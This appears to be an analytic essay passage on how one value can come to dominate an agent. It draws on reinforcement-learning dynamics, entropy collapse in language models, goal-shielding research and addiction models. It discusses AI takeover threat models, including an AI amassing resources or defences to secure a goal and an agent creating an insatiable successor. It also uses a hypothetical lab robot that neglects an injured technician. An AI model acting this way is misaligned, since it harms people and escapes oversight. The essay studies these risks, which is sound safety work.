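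A limit on reward does not guarantee good behaviour either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1. The agents also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and received a homeostatic reward for relieving them. This reward could not total more than 0.75 in one episode, the drive at the start. The agents reached the goal reliably in 71 of 80 training runs. When they also had an action that reset all three needs at once, they did so in only 2 of 80.

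The reward did not favour this outcome. In each of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75, and the best route that Metoyer found used the reset once or twice on the way. The agents failed to learn that route, and their choices stayed close to random. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the task again. The cap limited how much the agents could gain from the reset but did not stop the reset from interfering with their learning.

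### Being sure that a goal is met

The essay about satisfied AIs raises the further objection that an agent can always try to be more certain its goal is secure, even if the goal has a clear stopping point. An AI that wanted only to have a particular car painted red could use spare resources to check the colour repeatedly, or to build defences against anyone who might repaint it.

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its battery is at the set point, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If being right is worth 1, successive checks are worth 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and so on. Every check is worth something, so a robot with nothing else to do would keep checking. If each check meant losing experiments worth 0.005, the robot would stop after two.

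A competing value that cannot be satisfied can therefore limit certainty-seeking, because it gives the agent a better use for its resources. The objection is strongest against an agent whose goals can all be satisfied, which is the kind of agent the safety argument recommends. Such an agent would need a penalty on effort or resource use to make it stop seeking certainty. A homeostatic goal for resource use could supply one, if the agent counted using too much as a failure.

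*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* answers a similar argument, about an AI that gathers power to keep one house safe. It argues that an agent need not care about the whole world. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any person and never tries to hack its way out of the game. Because it considers only those moves, it has no way to gather resources to make a win more certain. This works well for chess, but an AI that runs a laboratory needs a much wider range of actions.

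Another approach is to give the agent a goal that doesn't require certainty. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to bring the expected value of some variable to a given target. A robot that aimed to recharge successfully nine times in ten, on average, would have no reason to put more resources into making the tenth attempt succeed.

A satiable agent could still build an insatiable one if that were an easy way to reach its target. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* suggests that this would probably have drawbacks for an agent with several objectives, because the new machine's side effects would count against the others. This would protect only what those other objectives cover.

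## Reinforcement that strengthens what is already strong

Most of the routes to takeover described so far depend on planning. An imbalance can also grow through reinforcement alone, in an agent that never looks ahead, because an agent learns mainly from what it does. Its most-used strategies get the most chances to gain strength, even if a neglected one would earn more reward.

### Two strategies

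Suppose the laboratory robot is still learning what to do when a technician cuts her hand. It can fetch the first-aid kit or keep working, and it has a numerical preference for each, x for fetching and y for working. Most learning systems convert such preferences into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax. The probability of fetching is

p = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

Equal preferences give p = 1/2, and a lead of 3 for fetching gives about 95 per cent.

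If fetching earns a reward of f and working earns w, the robot's average reward is pf + (1 − p)w. A policy-gradient method changes each preference in proportion to the effect that a small increase in it would have on the average reward. A small increase in x raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and each unit of p adds f − w to the average reward. So each update changes x by

η p(1 − p)(f − w)

where η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that the designer picks. The update changes y by the same amount in the opposite direction.

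If fetching earns more, x rises and y falls, at a speed that depends on p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the robot fetches the kit half the time and 0.0099 when it does so 1 per cent of the time. For the same reward difference, a strategy used 1 per cent of the time recovers about 25 times more slowly than one used half the time.

The probability itself moves more slowly still. Each unit of change in the preferences moves p by only p(1 − p), so the factor counts twice, and at 1 per cent p rises about 640 times more slowly than at one half. With a reward difference of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the robot needs these numbers of updates before it fetches the kit half the time:

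| How often the robot fetches the kit at the start | Updates until it does so half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 70 |
| 1% | about 540 |
| 0.1% | about 5,100 |

The better strategy still wins in every row, so on average reinforcement makes recovery slow but doesn't prevent it. That isn't enough to support the takeover argument.

### How luck can settle the matter

The formula gives the average change, but a real learner tries one strategy at a time. Suppose that fetching and working both earn a reward of 1, so that on average neither preference should change. REINFORCE, an early and simple policy-gradient method, still uses every reward to raise the preference for whatever the agent has just done. When the robot fetches the kit, fetching's lead over working grows by 2η(1 − p), and when it keeps working, the lead shrinks by 2ηp. These changes cancel when averaged over many runs, but not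 within a single run.

With a learning rate of 0.5, a robot that happens to fetch the kit five times in a row will then fetch it 83 per cent of the time. Each choice makes the robot more likely to repeat it, so the first five choices are all the same in about 27 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for five tosses of a fair coin.

The lead can shrink later, but it changes more slowly as it grows, so an imbalance that arose by luck tends to last. A cruder learning rule, in which each reward raises the preference for the chosen strategy by 0.5 and leaves the other preference alone, can make the imbalance permanent. Once the robot has fetched the kit ten more times than it has kept working, it fetches the kit more than 99 per cent of the time, and the chance that it will never again work through an injury is about 98 per cent.

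Designers can remove much of this effect by rewarding a choice only for how far it beats the agent's average reward. If both strategies always earn 1, neither beats the average and neither preference changes. Luck then matters only when the rewards vary, for example because a technician sometimes has a plaster in her pocket and doesn't need the kit.

### Slow escape from a bad start

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) worked out how long the average recovery takes, proving that the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. But their bound on the shortfall also contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best strategy has during training, so a c of 0.01 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

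In one of the paper's examples, three strategies earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the learner starts by trying them 5, 1 and 94 per cent of the time, it quickly finds the best one. If it starts with 1, 5 and 94 per cent instead, the second-best strategy gains preference over four times as fast as the best, because the learner tries it five times as often. The learner then has to move from the poor strategy to the second-best before it moves to the best.

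In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, published the same year, Mei, Xiao and colleagues described the region around each inferior strategy as a gravity well. They ran 20 simulations with six strategies, random rewards and random starting points. In the unlucky runs, learners took many orders of magnitude longer to settle on the best strategy. The researchers also proved that for some starting points, the time to escape is at least a constant divided by the product of the reward gap and the best strategy's starting probability. Larger learning rates did not reliably help.

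These runs used exact average updates, so chance played no part after the start. The cause was the factor p, which comes from the softmax. Mei and colleagues tried replacing the softmax with the escort transform, which can change the factor from p to its square root. For a strategy with a probability of 0.01, the factor is then 0.1 instead of 0.01. How strongly reinforcement favours an established strategy therefore depends partly on which formula the designer chooses.

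*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a later result that is less favorable to the softmax. In problems with many linked situations, a learner can take exponentially long, or longer, to make even moderate progress.

### When learning one thing undoes another

So far the two strategies have competed in a single situation. Different values usually apply in different situations, and a robot that learned each response separately could improve in each. But neural networks share weights between situations, so a change that helps in one can hurt in another.

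*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies the simplest case, in which a learner faces two situations that call for different actions, and one of its weights makes the same action more likely in both. In the laboratory, the situations might be an injury, which calls for the kit, and a quiet room, which calls for an experiment. Every rewarded experiment makes the robot more likely to go to the bench in both situations, and so slightly less likely to fetch the kit when someone is injured.

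Suppose the robot acts rightly 50 per cent of the time in a quiet room and 10 per cent of the time after an injury. In Schaul and colleagues' equations, its performance then improves at a rate of 0.10 in the quiet room and worsens at a rate of 0.006 after an injury. They call such a condition winner-take-all. In this example it arises whenever J(1 − J), where J is the probability of acting rightly in a situation, is more than twice as large for one situation as for the other. If both performances start low, more than half of starting points lead directly into it.

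Once the robot nearly always does the right thing in a quiet room, that situation produces almost no further updates, and the robot begins to learn about injuries. It starts from a lower level than before, so it goes through a long plateau. With eight situations, the learners acquired the last few responses one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

The plateaus require both interference between situations and a learner that learns from its own choices. When Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own weights, the interference and the plateaus disappeared. The plateaus also disappeared when they trained the learner on the right answers. The speed of learning then depends on 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), where J is the fraction of the time the learner is right, so a learner that is right 1 per cent of the time learns almost as fast as it ever will.

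In this model, the robot ends up doing the right thing in both situations. Interference can suppress Help for a long time, but the suppression ends by itself if training continues and people keep getting injured. If the robot chose quieter shifts, it would encounter fewer injured people, and the suppression could last longer. Schaul and colleagues expect real agents to spend more time where they already earn rewards, which would strengthen the effect. But they also note that many deep reinforcement-learning systems show no plateaus, perhaps because engineers already use stabilizing methods such as putting rewards on a common scale.

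### Features that never develop

Interference slows the learning of a response the agent will eventually acquire. In a related effect, early success removes the pressure to learn some things at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features in the training data slow a network's learning of rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, gives the effect a general mathematical form for classifiers, networks that learn to sort examples into categories. Such a network learns most from examples that it gets wrong or is unsure of. With the usual training objective, an example on which the network is undecided has about 75 times as much effect on learning as one that it gets right with 99.3 per cent confidence. If one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, the example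 therefore contributes little to further learning, and the network does not develop the other useful features in it.

In the simplest experiment, the network had to separate two interlocking groups of points. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal position of each point. Training for longer, changing the network's architecture and adding several standard safeguards did not help. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs did help, because it stopped horizontal position from becoming so dominant.

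Suppose that in the robot's training every injury involved visible blood. The robot might learn to bring the kit whenever it sees red and never learn to respond to a cry of pain. Its Help value would then not lead it to help a technician who had received an electric shock. Starvation would have limited Help's scope while it was forming, before any rivalry with Results began. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful, since a network that ignores weak features may avoid learning accidental patterns. Their theory covers classifiers, and they did not test whether starvation also affects the motives of an agent that learns from reward.

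### Policy entropy in language models

Reinforcement often reduces the variety of what a learner does. Researchers measure this variety with policy entropy, the sum of −p ln(p) over the available actions, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely actions, 0.06 for a 99 to 1 split, and 0 for a learner that always does the same thing.

When one of two strategies leads the other by z, a small change in z changes the entropy by −z p(1 − p) times that change. So entropy falls when the leading strategy gains and rises when the trailing one does.

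Language models choose each token, a word or part of a word, with a softmax, so the same arithmetic applies to them. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Entropy fell sharply at the start of training and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

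The researchers found that one curve fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, a model with an entropy of 0.6 scores about 0.44, one with an entropy of 0.3 scores 0.53, and one with no entropy left scores 0.6, the highest possible score, b − a. Using only the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues predicted final scores on mathematics with an average error of 0.5 percentage points for one family of models. They add that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with different models or training data.

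They also explain why entropy falls. In their runs, the answers a model was already likely to give tended to be the ones that earned high rewards. The same pattern lowers entropy in the case of two strategies. The fall may simply be what learning looks like in a model whose confidence is already well placed, but it becomes harmful when the model stops finding better answers.

#### Remedies

One remedy is to reward variety directly. If the designer adds τ times the entropy to the robot's reward, each update changes a preference by η p(1 − p)(Δ − τz), where Δ is the reward difference and z is the lead. The preferences settle when z equals Δ/τ. Two equally rewarded strategies would therefore return to equal use, even if chance had favored one of them at the start. Mei and colleagues proved in their work on convergence rates that such a bonus makes learning much faster when the updates are exact.

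The entropy bonus works less well in language models. Cui and colleagues found that simple versions were ineffective, so they limited the updates that lower entropy most. One method, Clip-Cov, ignores the updates for some of the tokens that were both likely and highly rewarded. Another, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to such tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, reports average scores on seven mathematics tests. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.6 after ordinary training, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. A model with 32 billion parameters gained more, rising from 45.8 to 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov.

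#### Rival explanations

Ordinary training in these experiments used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Like many policy-gradient methods, it clips updates, which limits how far one update can shift a probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping changes entropy even when rewards are random. The limit on increases lowers entropy, and the limit on decreases raises it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise found that entropy changed with clipping where Cui and colleagues' analysis predicted that it would stay constant, and questioned whether entropy affects performance. Some of the loss of variety may therefore come from the training method and not from the success of answers the model already favoured.

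*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes collapse as an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and those that lower it, which is close to Cui and colleagues' account. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead attributes it to random variation that accumulates over long training, as in the example of the two equally rewarded strategies. In *STARE* (2026), making a model's choices more random while it generates answers only delayed the collapse.

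The factor p(1 − p) also appears in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which studied models that had first learned to imitate example answers. The collapse was worse in models that had spent longer on this earlier training. If a model gets all its answers to a question wrong, or all of them right, GRPO has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers per question, a model with less than an 8.3 per cent chance of success will get all eight wrong more than half the time. Its weak tendency to produce good answers then goes unreinforced and can fade further.

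Falling entropy is not always a fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes high entropy as a sign of an incoherent model and recommends a middle range. It also records a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which point the agent had stopped exploring. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, counts a fall as collapse only if it persists while the reward has stopped improving. The trainers then go back to a version from before the collapse and continue with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for variety.

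### Variety of actions and variety of values

None of this shows that language models lose values as their entropy falls. A robot that always fetches the kit after an injury and always runs experiments in a quiet room has a policy entropy of zero, yet Help still guides its response to injuries and Results still guides what it does when the room is quiet. A robot that had lost Help but chose at random among ten equally good experiments would have an entropy of 2.3. Most of the language-model experiments concern mathematics, where a lost strategy is usually one of several ways to solve a problem that serve the same aim.

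To link this loss of strategies to values, researchers would need a case in which the strategies that disappear serve a different value from those that remain. They could train a model in situations where two of its learned values lead to different actions, let its entropy collapse, and then test it in new situations where the same values conflict. One reason to test beyond the training tasks is that, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy also fell on prompts from outside the training domain, although more slowly than on prompts from within it. But a model can become more certain of its answers without any change in its values.

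They would also have to distinguish a weak strategy from a weak value. A robot that has stopped fetching the kit may still call a colleague or move its equipment out of the technician's way. If it does, Help still influences its plans, and the robot has lost only one way of helping.

The work on earlier imitation training suggests that a model can keep strategies it seems to have lost. The models became less likely to produce correct answers, but the range of problems they could solve at all shrank much less. A similar test would show whether the robot still had Help. The laboratory could make the robot fetch the kit a few times and reward it each time. If it soon went back to helping people in other ways, Help had survived, as the miser's extravagance did. If it learned each kind of help as slowly as a new robot would, Help was probably gone.

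## How human goals inhibit competing goals

Some psychologists think that pursuing one goal makes competing goals harder to call to mind, an effect they call goal shielding. For example, a woman finishing a job application on the day it is due may forget that she meant to ring her mother, and remember as soon as she has sent it off. The forgotten goal loses its influence for a while without becoming any weaker. During that time, one aim largely determines what a person thinks of doing. Reinforcement changes values slowly, but goal shielding takes seconds and affects people whose values are otherwise in reasonable balance.

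### Goals in a network

*A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) includes goal shielding in a wider account of motivation. It treats a goal as a mental representation of something a person wants to bring about, and this representation follows the same rules as other ideas in memory. A word, a smell or the thought of another person can activate a goal, much as cues trigger values in shard theory.

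*The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) describes a network that links goals to one another and to the means of reaching them. Some links facilitate, as when the thought of getting fit brings running to mind, and others inhibit. The goals also share a limited supply of attention, so the more one goal receives, the less is left for the rest.

In the laboratory robot, Results weakened Help only through the plans that the robot made. An inhibitory link would let Results reduce Help's bid directly. If the link cut Help's bid for fetching the first-aid kit from 8 to 5, that plan's total would be 3, against 4 for the experiment. The robot would keep working while the technician bled, even though its plans and circumstances had not changed.

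### Measuring inhibition

Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) reported six studies of goal shielding in *Forgetting all else*. According to Köpetz, they measured it with the lexical decision task, in which a person decides as fast as possible whether a string of letters is a word. People recognise a word sooner when the idea behind it is already active, so an unusual delay suggests that something is inhibiting the idea.

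Before each decision, the researchers showed a prime, a stimulus meant to activate an idea. The prime was either the goal a person was pursuing, called the focal goal, or a control word. Participants took longer to recognise words for their other goals after the focal goal than after a control word. In an invented example, if someone recognised "piano" in 600 milliseconds after a control word and in 630 after "study", the extra 30 milliseconds would measure how far the goal of studying inhibits the goal of learning the piano. The researchers also had participants recognise control words, to check that the prime had not slowed every response.

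The delay was longer in people who were more committed to the focal goal. In goal-systems theory, commitment depends on how much a person values the outcome and how likely she thinks she is to achieve it. The delay also varied with people's tenacity and their need for closure, a preference for a definite answer over uncertainty.

Mood also affected inhibition, depending on the kind of goal. According to *Interpersonal Protection* (Roman, 2018), the theory links anxiety to stronger inhibition when people pursue obligations, and depression to stronger inhibition when they pursue ideals. On this theory, an anxious man preparing his tax return would be especially likely to forget his other plans.

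Inhibition was stronger when the other goal served the same overall purpose as the focal one, and weaker when it helped the focal goal. The theory predicts that a woman who has decided to get fit by running will inhibit the goal of swimming more than the goal of sleeping well. Swimming doesn't oppose running, whereas the argument about takeover predicts that a dominant value will mainly suppress values that oppose it. She loses little by inhibiting the goal of swimming, because running will make her fit anyway. Some goal shielding therefore looks more like settling on one way to serve a value than like one value suppressing another.

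Shah and colleagues also found that shielding helped people to reach their goals. Köpetz describes the interference from competing goals that shielding helps to reduce. In an earlier experiment, participants solving anagrams saw a phrase, too briefly to notice it, that named the task they expected to do next. Compared with participants who saw a control phrase, they persisted less with the anagrams, solved fewer and reacted less strongly to news of their success or failure.

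### From words to choices

Köpetz studied how active goals affect the choice of means, which is closer to capture than a delay in recognising a word. A multifinal means serves several goals at once, as cycling to work provides both transport and exercise. In her first study, people choosing lunch who were subtly reminded of other goals narrowed their choice to foods that would save them time. The other goals influenced the plans for lunch without replacing the goal of eating, as in a small merger.

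Her third study set the goal of eating against the goal of dieting. When people were highly committed to eating, they inhibited the goal of dieting, and their choice of foods widened to roughly what it would have been without that goal. Dieting no longer influenced which plans they considered, so control and displacement, two of the three conditions for capture, held for that choice. The study tested only a single choice of food, so it provides no evidence about persistence.

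### Temptations that activate the stronger goal

If people always inhibited the goals they were not pursuing at the moment, temptations would be very hard to resist. A dieter who smelled pizza would start thinking about eating and then inhibit the goal of losing weight just when she needed it. In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments* attributes this prediction to the goal conflict model of eating, which Stroebe, Mensink and colleagues (2007) tested in *Why dieters fail*.

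Fishbach, Friedman and Kruglanski proposed in 2003 that the opposite can happen. In Köpetz's summary of their work, people who are good at self-control have learned to activate their more important goal when they meet a temptation. For them, the sight of cake brings the diet to mind, and thinking of the diet inhibits thoughts of cake. In-Mind presents the two theories as complementary, with the first explaining why dieters often fail and this one explaining why some succeed.

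A link of this kind would protect a value from one of the main routes to takeover. The robot chose the night shift while Help was inactive. If the thought of any long stretch of uninterrupted work had activated Help, Help would have influenced that choice. But the same kind of link can protect a value that already dominates. A miser who sees a warm coat may think first of his savings, so the sight of something he might enjoy strengthens his thrift. The link benefits whichever goal the person has practised protecting.

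### Progress and switching

People also ease off a goal once they feel they have made progress on it. In four studies reported in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, Fishbach and Dhar (2005) found that perceived progress on one goal freed people to pursue others that conflicted with it. For example, a student pleased with a morning's work may go out that evening.

Köpetz adds that the effect of an achievement depends on how the person interprets it. If the student sees the morning's work as a sign of progress, she relaxes, but if she sees it as a sign of how much she cares about her studies, she is likely to keep working and inhibit competing goals. A person who takes every success as confirmation that she is a scholar would therefore lack one of the usual reasons to stop working.

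Thürmer, Scheier and Carver (2019), in *On the Mechanics of Goal Striving*, tested the theory that people who progress faster than they expected will reduce their effort, which is called coasting, and shift to another goal. In two experiments, participants had a target for correct answers and a target for fast ones, and earned a bonus for reaching both. Participants both coasted and shifted, although the researchers note that evidence for either is scarce.

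This mechanism can work even for a goal that has no end. A novelist may never feel that she has written enough, but she can still be ahead of schedule one afternoon and take the rest of the day off. The mechanism fails if her expectations rise as fast as her output, because then she is never ahead.

### The dilemma between shielding and monitoring

People who shut out distractions to protect a goal may miss something important, but they are easily distracted if they stay alert to everything around them. The psychologist Thomas Goschke has described this as a dilemma between shielding the current goal and monitoring the background for a reason to switch. People therefore have to adjust the balance to their circumstances.

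The robot can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that it notices an injury only when it stops to look round the room. Each look costs 1 in lost work, somebody gets hurt once in every 100 steps on average, and each step that an injured person waits costs 2. If the robot looks every k steps, an injured person waits k/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is

1/k + 0.01 × 2 × k/2 = 1/k + k/100

This is lowest when k is 10. If injuries were four times as common, the robot should look every 5 steps.

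So far the robot gives the injured person full weight when it decides how often to look. If shielding reduced that weight to a quarter during the decision, the robot would look only every 20 steps. Shielding would then weaken the monitoring that is supposed to limit it. The interval would stay at 20 if the robot decided again under the same inhibition, and would grow only if inhibition became stronger the longer the robot worked undisturbed.

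### How good the evidence is

Much of this research depends on priming. Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) ran five early experiments that activated a goal without participants' awareness. People primed to perform well did better on an intellectual task, and those primed to cooperate replenished a shared resource more readily. Priming research lost much of its credibility in the 2010s, when other laboratories failed to reproduce some of its best-known findings, including one that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

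The failures do not affect all kinds of priming equally. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) reviews earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One found that words linked to hostility lead people to judge others as more hostile, and another found that words shown too briefly to notice affect how people process what comes next. Dai's own meta-analysis covers overt behaviour, which the walking-speed study also measured. The lexical decision task measures how people process words, so the basic shielding result rests on one of the better-supported kinds of priming. Claims that a prime changes what people do or how long they persist are less well supported.

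Even if the delay is real, it may be a side effect of how memory works and need not exist to protect the focal goal. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) proposes an explanation based on retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some memories makes related ones harder to recall. This would fit the finding that inhibition is strongest between goals with the same purpose, since such goals are probably closely related in memory.

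In *Whither Inhibition?*, Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) argue that psychologists have never agreed on what inhibition is and should treat it as an outcome people try to achieve rather than a mental process. Goal shielding would then be a result that people can reach in several ways, such as by directing their attention away from competing goals.

Roman ran four experiments to test whether thinking of someone who helps a person resist distractions would strengthen shielding, and the results were mixed. In the first, participants who thought of such a person remembered more words related to their goal than unrelated ones, but the effect depended on their capacity for self-control. Several other effects in the series were only marginally significant. In a taste test of unhealthy food, some participants resisted less after thinking of such a person.

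Newer work often applies the theory without testing its foundations. For example, *Internal security vs. external options* (2025) uses goal shielding to explain why some employees behave unethically on their employer's behalf. This behavior is poor evidence for shielding, because loyalty or fear of dismissal could also explain it.

### What ends shielding

In ordinary life, shielding lets people pursue their goals in turn. *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?* (2021) describes it as a way to put one goal first temporarily, so that people can pursue several without constant conflict. The woman with the job application still wants to speak to her mother, and shielding only determines which she does first.

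A goal's influence most obviously ends when the person completes it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin thought that a goal creates a tension which lasts until the person reaches the goal or gives it up. In experiments reported in *Consider it done!* (2011), unfinished goals caused stray thoughts during reading and poorer performance on anagrams. Both effects disappeared when participants could make a specific plan for the unfinished goal.

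The result implies that if a busy man decides to visit his sister on Sunday, the decision may stop him from thinking about her even if he never goes. Similarly, a planner controlled by one value could easily keep its other values out of consideration by scheduling actions that serve them and then postponing those actions.

To complete a goal, a person also has to recognise that she has finished. In *Normal and Pathological Consequences of Encountering Difficulties in Monitoring Progress toward Goals*, Liberman and Dar suggest that obsessive-compulsive disorder involves difficulty in monitoring progress, and use hand washing as one example. Someone who can't tell whether her hands are clean has no clear point at which to stop, even though she can achieve the goal of having clean hands.

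Fatigue may also end shielding, but the evidence is doubtful. Köpetz describes an experiment in which people who had tried to control their emotions during an upsetting film gave up sooner on squeezing a handgrip. Later attempts across many laboratories to reproduce such results found little or no effect.

A new cue can interrupt a goal before the person is finished or tired. Herbert Simon, a cognitive psychologist and AI researcher, argued that emotions do this by giving a neglected goal higher priority. The father whose child stops breathing is an extreme case. But a cue works only if the person notices it and it still moves him.

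Even temporary shielding can do permanent harm. *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*, a 2025 review, suggests that someone in acute distress may not think of seeking help, though they might in other circumstances, and that anxiety and acute stress may increase inhibition. If so, the person's other concerns are still there, and an interruption can give those concerns time to return to mind.

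Shielding could become capture only if several of the things that usually end it failed together. The goal would need to have no recognisable end. The person's expectations would have to keep rising with her achievements, because if she were pleased with her progress she could still turn to something else. She would also have to stop meeting the cues for her other goals, or stop responding to them.

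Her other goals would also have to weaken, because goals that are only inhibited can return. Years of neglect might weaken them if goals fade when nothing rewards them, as Help did on the night shift under weight decay. Ideological obsession may come close to this, because obsessed people suppress other goals whenever they encounter them, according to *The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession*. Addictive drugs may narrow a person's wants in a similar way.

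## Addiction and the narrowing of what a person wants

Goal shielding usually ends when a person finishes a task or notices something more urgent. In addiction, one desire can keep its advantage for years. Families often say that a drinker no longer cares about anything else. He may have stopped caring about his children, or he may care as much as ever but never get round to seeing them. Or he may drink the same amount at the same hour every day and otherwise live much as he did before.

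### Fixed drinking and neglected interests

*Alcohol dependence* (Edwards and Gross, 1976) described a syndrome with seven elements, one of which is that drinking becomes less varied. An ordinary drinker may have beer at lunch one day, nothing the next and a great deal at a party on Saturday. Someone starting to drink heavily often varies his drinking more. As dependence advances, he drinks mainly to relieve or prevent withdrawal symptoms such as shaking and nausea. He then drinks the same on workdays and holidays, whatever his mood or company.

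Another element, which Edwards and Gross call salience, concerns the rest of the drinker's life. Their typical patient used to be proud of his house, but now the paint is peeling. He used to take his children to football matches but now spends no time with them, and his income goes on drink. Edwards and Gross tell doctors to look for a change in priorities, because some people who aren't dependent also drink without much regard for the consequences. Displacement, one of the conditions for capture, also requires a change.

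Both kinds of narrowing influenced later diagnosis. According to Schuckit (1995), in *Alcohol Dependence*, the American psychiatric manual of 1987 based its description of alcoholism mainly on Edwards and Gross's account. The current criteria for substance use disorders, as *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* quotes them, include "giving up important social, occupational, or recreational activities because of substance use". The international classification, ICD-10, has a similar criterion, the progressive neglect of other interests and pleasures. But *Alcohol consumption* notes that ICD-10 requires only three of six criteria for a diagnosis of dependence. A woman with cravings, a high tolerance and withdrawal symptoms can therefore be diagnosed while doing her job well and seeing her friends every week.

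A diagnosis of dependence is therefore not enough to establish capture. A rigid drinking routine isn't enough either, for the same reason that low policy entropy doesn't show that a robot has lost a value. A man who drinks exactly four pints every evening may be a devoted father. The lack of a routine doesn't rule out capture, since a man whose drinking follows no pattern may have lost everything else he cared about.

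### A learning signal that prediction cannot cancel

The neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed a mechanism by which a drug could come to outweigh other rewards. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), started from temporal-difference learning, a method in which an agent estimates the future reward that it can expect from each state and corrects the estimate by experience. If the agent moves from a state with estimate V to a state with estimate V′, after a delay d, and receives a reward R on arrival, its prediction error is

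δ = γᵈ(R + V′) − V

where γ is the discount factor. The agent then adds ηδ to V, where η is the learning rate. Once it predicts the reward correctly, δ is zero and V stops changing. Brief bursts of dopamine in the brain seem to carry a signal like δ. Dopamine cells fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward, and after learning they fire at the cue that predicts the reward instead.

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the animal expected it. Redish modelled this by adding a fixed amount D to the error and never letting the error fall below D:

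δ = max(γᵈ(R + V′) − V + D, D)

The error now stays positive however well the agent predicts the drug, so V keeps growing.

In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and D was 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring delays and later rewards, V for a natural reward of 1 levels off at 1. V for the drug passes 1 after about 36 uses and then gains 0.0025 with every use, so it reaches 2 after roughly 400 more. Redish's agent chooses between options in proportion to their values. If the alternative is worth 1, the agent goes from choosing the drug half the time to choosing it two-thirds of the time over those 400 uses. If the alternative is worth 4, the agent chooses the drug only a third of the time even after those uses.

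Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. When he reduced dopamine's effect by 1 per cent with each use, the value stayed finite and the simulated agent behaved similarly.

Other researchers later tested predictions of the model, and *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews the results. One prediction was that further use always raises a drug's value. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, but the results did not fit this prediction.

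The model also predicts that blocking should not occur with drugs. If an animal has already learned that food follows a light, it learns nothing about a tone that researchers later add to the light, because there is no prediction error. In the model, a drug always produces an error, so the animal should learn about the tone too. The first tests found blocking with drugs nonetheless. Jaffe and colleagues later found normal blocking with nicotine in most rats, but not in those that responded most strongly to it. Those same rats showed blocking with food. The model may therefore describe the minority of animals that become addicted better than it describes drug use in general.

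Gambling is a problem for the model. As *Disordered gambling* points out, the model implies that drugs have a unique power to addict, yet people become addicted to gambling without taking a drug.

Redish's model doesn't search over plans, so the drug has no planner to capture. A real agent, though, may use stored values like V to judge its plans. Its search would then work as well as before, but the agent would overrate every plan that led to the drug, which would be capture through scoring. Redish notes that the model's "actions" need not be simple movements, because addicts find drugs in very flexible ways.

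### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished how much an animal pursues a reward from how much it enjoys it. According to Redish, they altered rats' brain chemistry and watched the animals' faces for signs of pleasure and disgust. Changes to dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but not the rats' expressions, which did respond to changes in the brain's opioid signals. Berridge and Robinson concluded that drugs which raise dopamine increase "wanting" without necessarily increasing "liking". In human studies in the 1960s, people were not always keenest to repeat the electrical brain stimulation they found most pleasant.

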